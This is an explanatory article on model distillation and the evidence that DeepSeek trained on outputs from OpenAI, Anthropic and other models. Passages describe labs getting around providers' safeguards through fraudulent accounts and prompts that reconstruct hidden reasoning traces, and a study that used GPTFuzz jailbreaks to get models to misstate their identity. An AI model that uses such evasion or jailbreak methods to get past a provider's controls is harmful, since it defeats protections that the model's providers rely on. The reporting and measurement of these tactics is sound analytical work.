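# How much distillation can explain DeepSeek's low-cost capabilities

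## What distillation is and what "low cost" means

In February 2026, OpenAI told the China committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek, an AI company in Hangzhou, was free-riding on American AI by training its models on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation. DeepSeek says its own efficient engineering let it come close to the best American models at a small fraction of the usual cost.

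A company may both engineer well and learn from a rival's model, in which case the question is how much each contributed. But "distillation" covers several techniques, some of which a paying customer can't use, and "low cost" has at least four meanings, which distillation affects to very different degrees.

### How training works

A language model treats text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It writes by drawing a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. The model's parameters, which are billions of numbers, determine the probabilities. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted.

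Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model goes through trillions of tokens of text and predicts each one from those before it. Peng, Lv and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Distillation for Large Language Models*, write the loss for a text of $n$ tokens as

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p_S(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, and $p_S$ is the probability that the model in training gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model rated at 0.5 adds 0.69 to the sum; one that it rated at 0.01 adds 4.6. This loss has the name cross-entropy. The result of pre-training is a base model, which continues text fluently but is a poor assistant. For its V4-Pro model DeepSeek used 33 trillion tokens at this stage, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report.

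Post-training makes the base model useful. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, which applies the same loss to a much smaller set of example answers so that the model learns to imitate them. The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. A program can grade a mathematics answer or run code against tests, but a human or another model has to judge an essay. DeepSeek followed this order for V4, then used distillation to merge more than ten of its own specialist models into one.

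### Three forms of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, usually stronger model, the teacher. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said big AI companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own large models. Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, sat on OpenAI's board until 2023.

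Output distillation is the simplest form. The teacher writes answers and the student learns to predict them, token by token, with the ordinary cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{output}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is an answer drawn from the teacher's probabilities $p_T$. This method is supervised fine-tuning on examples written by the teacher. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (2016) described it for machine translation as training a teacher, having it translate the training set, and training the student on those translations. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in the Interconnects newsletter, argues that "synthetic data" would be a better name for most of what people now call distillation.

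The word originally meant something narrower. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained a student to match all of the teacher's probabilities, including those for wrong answers. Their example was an image classifier looking at a picture of a BMW. It should give "garbage truck" a tiny probability, but one many times larger than it gives "carrot", and that ratio carries information about how the teacher generalises which the bare label "BMW" lacks. For a language model the loss is

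$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{logit}} = \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_T \parallel p_S) = \sum_t \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

where $v$ runs over the whole vocabulary and both probabilities depend on the text so far. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they part. (Hinton and colleagues minimised a cross-entropy with the teacher's probabilities as targets, which differs from this only by an amount that the student cannot change.) The name "logit distillation" comes from the logits, the raw scores $z_i$ that a model converts into probabilities:

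$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is normally 1. Raising it flattens the distribution, so that the small probabilities weigh more in the loss.

Hinton and colleagues showed how much a student model can learn from those small probabilities. On a standard test of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one made 146. When the small network was also trained to match the large one's softened probabilities, it made 74. They then removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they made one correction for the student's overall bias against that digit, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave to 3 when shown other digits.

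On-policy distillation changes who writes the text. In the first two forms a student usually practises on text that is not its own, but once in use it has to continue from its own sentences, mistakes included. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) tackled this mismatch by letting the student write the answers while the teacher supplies its probabilities at each position of the student's text. Recent work mostly uses the loss that *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) gives:

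$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on-policy}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_S \parallel p_T)$$

This is called reverse divergence because the two distributions have swapped places. The average is now weighted by the student's probabilities, so the penalty is largest for tokens to which the student gives a high probability and the teacher a low one. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) treats the same quantity as a reward for each token the student generates, $\log(p_T/p_S)$, which is positive when the teacher gives the token a higher probability than the student did. This feedback is far more detailed than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which often gives a single score for a whole answer.

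### What sampled text leaves out

Suppose the text so far is "To solve 3x + 6 = 12, first", and only four next tokens are possible. The probabilities below are invented. The "push" columns show how much one training step raises or lowers the student's logit for each token. This change is the target minus the student's current probability.

| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push if the teacher wrote "subtract" | Push from the teacher's full distribution | On-policy reward if the student writes it |
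| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| subtract | 0.60 | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.20 | +0.41 |
| divide | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.10 | +0.41 |
| factor | 0.09 | 0.10 | −0.10 | −0.01 | −0.11 |
| guess | 0.01 | 0.30 | −0.30 | −0.29 | −3.40 |

The loss is 0.92 for output distillation, 0.32 for logit distillation and 0.79 for the reverse divergence. These losses are on different scales, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The teacher gives "divide" a higher probability as a first step than the student does, but output distillation lowers the student's probability for "divide" because the teacher's sampled output was "subtract". Training on the teacher's full distribution raises the student's probability for "divide". A higher temperature would teach the student more about rare tokens. At $\tau = 2$, the teacher's probability for "guess" rises from 1% to about 6%.

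Sampling is unbiased but inefficient here. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times, the pushes would average out to exactly those in the full-distribution column. Estimating the 0.30 for "divide" with a standard error of three percentage points would take about 230 samples, and "guess" would appear in about one sample in a hundred. A customer normally sees only one draw at each of the thousands of positions in a long answer. So a student that learns from text alone can in principle reach the same result, but it needs more text and has to use regularities across many similar prompts to fill in what is missing from any single answer.

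### What a paying customer can do

Someone who buys access to a model sends a prompt and gets text back, which is enough for output distillation. Interconnects argues that this access doesn't allow logit distillation, because the services do not expose the information that method needs. Logit distillation can also require a lot of storage. Peng and colleagues, who had the teacher's weights, calculated that its complete distributions for 100 billion tokens would fill about 58.6 petabytes. They reduced this to 15 terabytes by keeping at most the 100 most likely tokens at each position.

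On-policy distillation requires even more from the provider, since the teacher has to score text written by another party's model. The full loss requires the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary at every position. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) uses only the 16 tokens that the student rates most likely, so a service that returned only the teacher's top tokens could omit some of them. A third form needs just one teacher probability per position, for the token that the student wrote. DeepSeek rejected it for V4 because it often made training unstable, and instead computed full distributions from its own teachers' internal states. Anyone who holds a teacher's weights can use all three forms. A customer can only approximate the third, for instance by paying for the teacher to correct the student's answers in words.

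Even output distillation may be incomplete, because companies often hide the reasoning trace, the step-by-step working that a reasoning model writes before it answers. Customers then get the answer without the trace, but the trace is more useful for teaching a student model to reason.

Besides writing model answers, a teacher can grade the student's work. Reinforcement learning on tasks that no program can check requires a judge, and a strong model with a list of criteria can serve as one. According to Interconnects, Anthropic says DeepSeek used its model Claude for this kind of grading, among other things. DeepSeek says that for V4 it trained its own model as the judge, with only a small set of human annotations. A teacher can also write mathematics problems with known answers, broken programs with tests that a repair must pass, or the grading criteria themselves. Whether the teacher grades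 or writes tasks, the student learns from its own attempts, so the teacher's influence may be large even if the student is never trained to imitate its text.

### Four meanings of "low cost"

The narrowest meaning of "low cost" is the price of the final training run, which is the chip-hours that produced the released model multiplied by an hourly rental rate. Teacher-written answers can lower this price by replacing some reinforcement learning, in which the model has to generate many attempts for each one worth keeping. But Interconnects points out that a developer who wants reinforcement learning at scale must still generate those attempts with the student itself, which is most of the expense. Fine-tuning also uses far less data than pre-training. The essay puts the fine-tuning set of Olmo 3, an open American model, at 20 billion tokens, about 0.06% of the 33 trillion on which DeepSeek pre-trained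 V4-Pro. That much teacher text does little to reduce the cost of pre-training unless it lets the developer use a smaller base model or a shorter run.

A company also has to pay for what makes that run possible, including failed experiments, salaries, data and the chips themselves. Distillation has more room to help with these costs. Toner told the senators that it cannot copy a model wholesale but can let a developer speed up or skip some phases of development. According to Interconnects, the Chinese laboratories have money but cannot obtain enough chips. For a company in that position, buying a rival's outputs is one of the few ways to get more computing. The computation runs on somebody else's chips, and the buyer pays as it goes instead of financing a cluster. The purchase is a research expense, so it would not appear in a count of chip-hours for the final run.

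Users who call DeepSeek's models low-cost mostly mean the price of running them. Franzen (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts with $0.003/1M off-peak cached-input rate...*, reported off-peak prices per million tokens of $0.15 for new input, $0.60 for output and $0.003 for input that the system has stored from an earlier request. The cost of serving a token depends chiefly on the model's architecture. DeepSeek's models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters, called the active parameters, to process each token. V4.1-Flash has 552 billion parameters, of which 8 billion are active for input and 16 billion for output. DeepSeek (2026) attributed its price cut to this design and to a smaller memory for stored text. Training on a teacher's answers can lower running costs if it makes a small network good enough to replace a large one, which is how Google produces its inexpensive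 Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, or if the student learns to reach an answer in fewer tokens. It does not lower a given network's cost per token. Prices also depend on business decisions, and a company may sell below cost.

The last meaning is capability per unit of training compute, or how well a model performs for the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training FLOP as six times the active parameters times the training tokens, which gives roughly 10²⁵ for the pre-training of V4-Pro. Distillation can distort this comparison most, because a student benefits from computing that the teacher's developer paid for and that isn't counted in the student's total. The student's design can therefore look more efficient than it is. Test scores alone can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of the teacher. In DeepSeek's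 own tests, the base version of V4-Flash, with 13 billion active parameters, scored 68.3 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, against 65.5 for the older V3.2, with 37 billion. Either better architecture or better training text, written by people or by another model, could produce that result.

### DeepSeek's models

The dates are those in DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026).

- **V3**, 26 December 2024: a general-purpose model.
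- **R1**, 20 January 2025: a reasoning model, which writes out a trace before its answer.
- **V3.2**, 1 December 2025: one model with both a thinking and a non-thinking mode, after an experimental version in September. It has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active.
- **V4**, 24 April 2026: V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters (49 billion active), and V4-Flash, with 284 billion (13 billion active). These were previews; the final versions followed in July and August.
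- **V4.1-Flash**, 10 September 2026: the smallest model of a new architecture. DeepSeek updated it on 17 October at unchanged prices. Riley (2026), in *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*, noted that the company called the release a "minor update" that shortens the model's answers, and did not say by how much.

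## The accusations and the access records behind them

On 12 February 2026, OpenAI sent the House China committee a letter titled "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI". It accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what American laboratories had developed, as Seetharaman and Arámburo reported for Reuters. The evidence was narrower than the accusation. According to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by the Taipei Times (2026), an internal review suggested that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had reached OpenAI's models through intermediaries that hid the source of the requests. OpenAI also said that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect the outputs of American models in "programmatic ways".

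Those observations are about access, and it is an inference that DeepSeek then trained on the outputs to build a successor to R1. The inference is reasonable, because people who collect a rival's outputs programmatically and hide their identity probably plan to use them, and training is the obvious use. But every developer who builds software on a language model uses it programmatically. Bloomberg's account also doesn't include the number of requests, their dates or a sample prompt, so a reader can't tell whether DeepSeek collected enough text to fine-tune a model or only enough to test one.

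The press accounts describe different techniques. Bloomberg described distillation as training on another model's output, while Seetharaman and Arámburo described it as having an established model evaluate a newer model's answers. A laboratory that uses a rival's model this second way may need very little text from it.

### The first allegations

OpenAI had made a weaker version of the charge a year earlier. On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, an OpenAI spokesperson said DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" based its models on OpenAI's outputs (Axios, *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output*, 2025). OpenAI said it had seen some evidence of distillation by groups in China. When Fortune (2025) asked about the evidence against DeepSeek, OpenAI declined to give details.

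The most concrete report from that week concerned Microsoft, OpenAI's partner. In autumn 2024, its security team had noticed accounts "possibly linked" to DeepSeek pulling large amounts of data through OpenAI's API, which lets software send prompts to a model. Microsoft and OpenAI blocked the accounts, The Decoder reported. Text collected that autumn could have been used in the post-training of V3 in December or of R1 a month later. Neither company said how much data the accounts had taken or what they had asked for.

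The second omission matters more for R1. Nathan Lambert, who wrote the Interconnects essay and worked on Olmo 3, recalls DeepSeek being accused of tricking OpenAI's service into revealing its hidden reasoning traces, which are far more useful for training a student model than answers alone.

Others soon stated the charge more confidently than OpenAI had. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, told Fox News of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. The House China committee investigated DeepSeek and found unlawful distillation "highly likely", according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, went further in *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), saying that OpenAI and Microsoft had claimed in January 2025 that R1 was partly trained on ChatGPT. In written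 testimony to the committee, Mahmood asserted that DeepSeek had carried out a distillation attack to create R1, and pointed to a DeepSeek paper about its use of external data. Meanwhile, the public learned very little more about what the blocked accounts had collected. The growing certainty about R1 is poor evidence in itself, because much of it seems to be based on the same few observations from late 2024.

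### Anthropic's count

Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* on 23 February 2026, eleven days after OpenAI's letter. In it, the company accused three Chinese laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek was listed first in the post but accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges.

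Anthropic said it had identified each laboratory with high confidence from network addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same actors. It said the DeepSeek accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, and that it had used the metadata to trace them to specific researchers. If accurate, this is strong evidence that DeepSeek staff were responsible for the accounts. Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its claims against them.

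Anthropic listed three uses, the first of which was reasoning. Prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed response and write it out step by step. The result is a reconstruction, which may differ from the hidden trace Claude would have produced. It is still usable training data, because developers fine-tune reasoning models on examples that contain a question, a plausible line of working and an answer.

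DeepSeek's accounts also had Claude grade answers against lists of criteria and rewrite politically sensitive queries, such as those about dissidents or party leaders, to be safe under Chinese censorship. Anthropic thought the likely purpose was to teach DeepSeek's models to steer conversations away from such topics. Such training makes a model more acceptable to Chinese regulators but no better at mathematics or programming, so some of the 150,000 exchanges probably contributed nothing to the capabilities in dispute. Anthropic did not publish a breakdown of the exchanges.

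Anthropic wrote in its post that the rapid advances of the Chinese laboratories "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". The post does not measure that dependence, and Anthropic has a stake in the question because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips. It argued in the same post that the apparent success of Chinese laboratories wrongly makes those controls look ineffective.

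Anthropic's evidence against MiniMax is better than its evidence against DeepSeek because it connects the access to a particular product. Anthropic detected the MiniMax campaign while it was running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training, and checked the timing against the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic named no product in DeepSeek's case. Lambert guessed that the data was for V4 but allowed that it could have been for another model.

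### How much text 150,000 exchanges make

Anthropic counted exchanges, while developers measure training data in tokens. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For DeepSeek that gives

$$150{,}000 \times 10{,}000 = 1.5 \text{ billion} \qquad\text{to}\qquad 150{,}000 \times 25{,}000 = 3.75 \text{ billion tokens.}$$

The table applies the same assumption to all three companies and compares the results with the 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

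| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens at 10,000 each | Tokens at 25,000 each | Multiple of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 3.75 billion | 0.08 to 0.19 |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 85 billion | 1.7 to 4.3 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 325 billion | 6.5 to 16 |

Lambert thought the combined data attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax could meaningfully improve a model's post-training. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 samples probably had a negligible effect on V4, because that is barely enough for a substantive experiment in language-model training. He suspected that a small team was responsible and that most of the company didn't know about its work. He also thought it extremely unlikely that Claude had served as a live grader during a reinforcement learning run, because the access was spread over so many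 accounts.

That last argument is weaker than the others. Anthropic interpreted the synchronised traffic as "load balancing" to raise throughput and reliability, and someone who wanted a dependable grader would need both. But the total still limits how large such a run could have been. If the student made 64 attempts at each task and Claude graded every one, 150,000 grades would cover about 2,300 tasks.

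DeepSeek's estimated use of Claude, 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, equals between 0.005% and 0.011% of the 33 trillion tokens in V4-Pro's pre-training, so the text that Anthropic recorded cannot have replaced any noticeable part of pre-training. It could have mattered more in post-training. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that distilling R1 takes about 4 billion tokens, only slightly more than the high estimate for DeepSeek's use of Claude. The recorded text could therefore be nearly enough to pass on a reasoning model's main skill if all of it consisted of good reasoning examples, but the uses that Anthropic listed make that doubtful.

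The estimate of tokens per exchange is uncertain too. Lambert applied it to Moonshot and MiniMax, whose accounts used Claude mostly for programming and agentic work, in which a model takes a long series of actions with tools. Scoring against a list of criteria or rewriting a political question can take far fewer tokens. At an average of 1,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's exchanges would total only 150 million tokens.

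The larger uncertainty is how much Anthropic's count missed. Anthropic could count only the exchanges that it detected, attributed to DeepSeek and served from its own models. Lambert noted that nobody outside the laboratories knows how much use went untracked, or how much involved other American models. On his assumption, DeepSeek would have needed 800,000 to 2 million exchanges to fill a fine-tuning set the size of Olmo 3's. That is 5 to 13 times what Anthropic found, and heavier use of two or three other companies' models could explain the difference. Text equal to 1% of V4-Pro's pre-training would have taken 13 to 33 million exchanges, about 90 to 220 times what Anthropic found, and an undetected campaign of that size is much harder to believe.

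### Why the token count is a poor guide to the effect

Lambert himself calls quantity a crude measure of impact, and it can mislead in both directions.

A small amount of teacher text can contribute a lot to a student model's training if the teacher writes tasks. Anthropic said that laboratories use Claude partly to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a teacher writes 10,000 programming tasks of 1,000 tokens each, including tests, for a total of 10 million tokens. If the student attempts every task 64 times and writes 20,000 tokens per attempt, it produces 12.8 billion tokens. The tasks might be essential to the result, yet they would make up less than 0.1% of all the tokens. The student's developer would still pay for nearly all of the computing, so the saving would be in the labour of writing tasks.

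A developer could similarly extend the influence of Claude's grades by training a judge on 50,000 of them, then using that judge to score millions of the student model's attempts. Anthropic did not claim that DeepSeek trained its V4 judge this way.

Much of the text a teacher model produces is never used for training. Lambert described most distillation as rather benign data processing, in which a model uses many tokens to clean and refine existing material and yields a few good ones. Developers also discard bad answers. Researchers have repeatedly seen a particular teacher's outputs make a student worse by interacting unexpectedly with the rest of the training data. A student also gains less from text that teaches a skill it already has. Lambert thought a laboratory without a full training pipeline for some skill could gain a great deal from a quick round of distillation in that area.

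### The agencies' advisory

The US government took up the companies' accusation in April 2026. On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, released a memorandum about "industrial-scale" Chinese distillation. Kratsios said the resulting models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). But he also said that the distillers could not replicate the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). The next day, the State Department sent a cable telling its diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments, according to Reuters' account in Dawn, *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026).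 DeepSeek released the V4 previews the same day.

On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation followed with a technical advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A, 2026), which named six companies. The agencies wrote that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the development strategy of Chinese AI companies as a group. This is the strongest official claim about how much distillation contributes, but the executive summary contains no estimate to support it. The agencies also asserted that distillers see "significantly shorter" development times and lower spending, again without a number.

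The agencies wrote that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since at least 2024 to train R1 and V3, targeting reasoning, specialised optimisations and domain-specific functions. CyberInsider listed the capabilities in more detail: step-by-step reasoning, legal specialisation, writing, agentic functions, API-driven tasks and the optimisation of supervised fine-tuning. A developer would add most of these skills in post-training.

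The release dates of the targeted models complicate the claim about R1 and V3. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the advisory's list of models that DeepSeek targeted includes GPT-5, several variants of GPT-4, Grok 4, preview versions of Gemini 2.5, and Claude models from 3.7 to Sonnet 4.5. Claude 3.7 came out in February 2025, a month after R1, and GPT-5 came out in August, so DeepSeek can't have distilled either into the original V3 or R1. It could have used Claude 3.7 for the updated R1 of mid-2025, and either model for V3.2 or V4. If the agencies are right about the whole list, most of it bears on models later than the two that made DeepSeek famous for its low-cost capabilities.

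That leaves the GPT-4 family as possible teachers of the original models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o can show their reasoning when asked, but they do not write the long, self-correcting traces that R1 became known for. The OpenAI model that did reason at length in late 2024 was o1, which is on neither SecureWorld's list nor CyberInsider's. The published parts of the government's case are therefore more consistent with V3 having learned from GPT-4o's answers than with R1 having learned from o1's reasoning, which DeepSeek has denied.

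The agencies also called DeepSeek's best-known number, the $5.6 million cost of training V3, misleading because it leaves out the true cost of data acquired through distillation. The figure covers only the final training run, so it leaves out all other data costs too. Buying teacher text also costs relatively little. At an assumed $15 per million tokens, 3.75 billion tokens would cost about $56,000, or 1% of the $5.6 million. To double the figure, DeepSeek would have had to buy some 370 billion tokens, nearly as much as the high estimate for Moonshot and MiniMax combined. The agencies' objection is stronger if "true cost" means what American companies spent on building the teachers. That sum is much larger, but it measures the value of what DeepSeek received, not what DeepSeek would have had to spend without it. SecureWorld pointed out that the agencies did no independent accounting.

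The officials gave a single total for the six companies, billions of tokens across millions of exchanges. Taken literally, that total casts doubt on the estimate of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, because Anthropic alone had counted more than 16 million exchanges for three of the six. If the total were 50 billion tokens, for example, the average would be at most about 3,000 per exchange, and DeepSeek's recorded use of Claude would shrink to under half a billion tokens. The officials may have used "billions" loosely, though.

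The advisory is not wholly independent confirmation of what the companies had said, because several of its details match Anthropic's February post. These include MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model within 24 hours and the prompts asking a model to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer. The agencies add DeepSeek's alleged use of models from Google and xAI, which Anthropic could not have seen in its own logs. They wrote cautiously that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* pointed out that this does not mean the government directed them. A spokesman for the Chinese embassy dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development.

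### GPT-6 Astra and the October update

The next accusation came from journalists. On 28 October 2026, The Information's *OpenAI’s Astra Model Becomes Top Distillation Target for China’s AI Labs* reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had relied heavily on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in early September. A day later, Reuters' *DeepSeek, Moonshot Used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra To Train Latest Models* (2026) passed on the claim that the models that had benefited were Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash update of 17 October.

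DeepSeek released the update about six weeks after Astra came out, which is enough time to collect Astra's answers and fine-tune an existing model on them. But DeepSeek had released the original V4.1-Flash on 10 September, only days after Astra, so distillation from Astra can't explain its architecture, its pre-training or the low prices that the architecture allows. Astra could have influenced only the changes between the September and October versions, such as the shorter answers. If the model learned to give shorter answers from Astra, then distillation did make it cheaper to use, since customers pay by the token, though nobody outside DeepSeek can calculate the saving.

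OpenAI's published findings from these months implicate Moonshot. On 30 September, OpenAI attributed much of a distillation campaign, under way since July, to people with ties to that company, according to Hindustan Times' *Chinese AI giants DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, also described it as an accusation against Moonshot. Because the campaign began in July, it must also have started on an older model than Astra. The claim about DeepSeek's update therefore rests on The Information's reporting, and no published access records support it.

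The reported choice of teacher is still plausible. According to IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026), the use of Astra followed Anthropic's tightening of its safeguards against distillation. Lambert had argued in February that Claude's value as a teacher of agentic skills would fall within months, as other models caught up. A laboratory that cares only about the quality of the text would switch teachers whenever another became better or easier to access. Any one provider's records are therefore a worse guide to total distillation, because a fall in traffic at Anthropic may mean only that the traffic moved to OpenAI.

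### From access to training

A provider's logs contain the prompts, the answers, the times, and any information about who owns the accounts. The provider can use them to establish that somebody at DeepSeek obtained certain outputs and to set a lower bound on how many. It can also learn something about intent from the prompts.

How much a provider can learn from its access records about whether a user is distilling its model depends on the prompts. Repetitive automated traffic is a weak sign, because a company testing a rival's model on benchmarks produces the same pattern. Grading requests are ambiguous too, since developers use strong models as graders both to train a system and to evaluate a finished one. Large numbers of requests for the reasoning behind existing answers are harder to explain innocently. Concealment is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic does not sell access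 to Claude in China, and an engineer in Hangzhou who wanted it only for ordinary programming help would also have had to hide.

The provider could not see how the text was used afterwards, because that happened on DeepSeek's computers. The researchers may have trained a released model on it, used it in an experiment that failed, or never used it. Even proof that V4 was trained on it would not show how V4 would have performed without it. Measuring that would require training the model twice, with and without the teacher's text, and only DeepSeek has the data to do so.

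The American companies could test whether DeepSeek trained on their models' answers, because DeepSeek releases its models' weights and the companies have the exact answers they sent to the suspect accounts. They could compute the probability that a DeepSeek model assigns to each token in those answers, then compare the results with those for similar answers that the accounts never received. A consistent difference across thousands of answers would suggest that the model had trained on them. Finding no difference would be weaker evidence that it had not, since a model may retain little of a text it saw once, and later reinforcement learning can obscure what remains. Anthropic's post includes no such test, and Bloomberg reported none from OpenAI's letter.

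## Signs of other companies' models in DeepSeek's answers

Anyone can question DeepSeek's models, so researchers without access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's records have searched the answers for signs of distillation from other companies' models. They started within days of V3's release. When asked what model it was, V3 identified itself as ChatGPT, according to Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT*. On 27 December 2024, the AI researcher Lucas Beyer reported that V3 had identified itself as ChatGPT in five of eight attempts and as DeepSeek-V3 in the other three.

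A language model cannot look up who made it, so it gives whatever name its training text makes most probable, unless the developer teaches it the right one in post-training. V3 could have learned the wrong name from fine-tuning on ChatGPT's answers or from pre-training on the web, which is full of text that people copied from ChatGPT. DeepSeek says its web data included text that OpenAI's models had generated.

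It is also common for models to misidentify themselves. Li, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus*, found that seven of 27 models did so. For example, Google's Gemini-Pro said in Chinese that it was Wenxin, a Baidu model. They attributed the mistake to hallucination because the models' outputs differed too much from those of the models they claimed to be. That difference rules out a relabelled copy, but a model could still have been trained on some of the other model's answers. A later survey, *Some models don't identify with their official name*, found that 36 of 102 models named a different model at least once. Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked in Chinese, claimed to be ChatGPT on one prompt and DeepSeek on another. Such answers don't by themselves prove distillation.

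*Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on the LessWrong forum, reports an experiment in which a model can claim to be another company's model after little or no fine-tuning on that model's answers. The experimenters asked the base version of Olmo 3 22 identity questions, eight times each, and it claimed to be a GPT model in 25.6% of its answers. After fine-tuning on 1,000 answers written by humans, it did so in 45.5%. After fine-tuning instead on 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, with every example that named a model or laboratory removed, it did so in 70.5%. After fine-tuning on answers from Claude Sonnet 4, it claimed to be Claude 52.8% of the time, compared with 2.8% after the human answers.

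The likely explanation is that pre-training had already linked each style of writing to a name. Olmo 3's pre-training text mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times and DeepSeek 65,831 times. When the experimenters had Claude's answers rewritten in clipped "caveman" English, nearly all the effect disappeared in two of the three models they tried.

The experiment was small, with one training run per setting, but it weakens the inference from V3's answers in two ways. Web text alone could have produced those answers. If OpenAI's answers were the cause, a thousand of them might have been enough, which is less than 1% of the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek.

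### Measuring identity and similarity

Lee, Zhou and colleagues tried to replace such anecdotes with scores in *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, published at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics. Their study has two parts.

The first is designed to make a model contradict the facts about its identity. The researchers began with 50 questions in several languages, such as which company developed the model and where its headquarters are. A program called GPTFuzz put these questions into jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's training, then kept the jailbreaks that worked and made new variations of them. GPT-4o-mini compared each reply with the facts about the model. The "strict" score is the share of attempts in which the model claimed to be another known model or product.

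V3 scored 0.25 and R1 0.29. Alibaba's Qwen-Max, at 0.25, and Zhipu's GLM-4-Plus were also among the most suspicious models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and ByteDance's Doubao gave almost no suspicious replies. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that some of the jailbreaks push a model towards role-play. They also calculated a "hard" score, which excludes cases where the prompt contained identity-related keywords. On that score, V3 fell to 0.07 and R1 to 0.05.

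Their results for base models suggest that the strict score mostly measures something other than distillation. The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.288, about the same as R1, while the post-trained version scored 0.082. Qwen2.5 72B went from 0.211 to zero. Base models trained on web text quite often claim to be other models, and post-training reduces or eliminates this. V3's score is therefore what one would expect if DeepSeek had put little effort into teaching the model its own name. The test can also miss distillation. Lee and colleagues describe Microsoft's Phi-4 as explicitly designed for distillation from GPT, yet it mostly said that Microsoft had developed it, alone or with OpenAI, and the test counts neither answer as a contradiction.

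The second part scores how closely a model's answers resemble those of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A judge model rates the similarity of two answers to the same prompt from 1 to 5, based on style, logical structure and content. The prompts come from three public sets, one of them mathematical. The table's last column gives a simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words.

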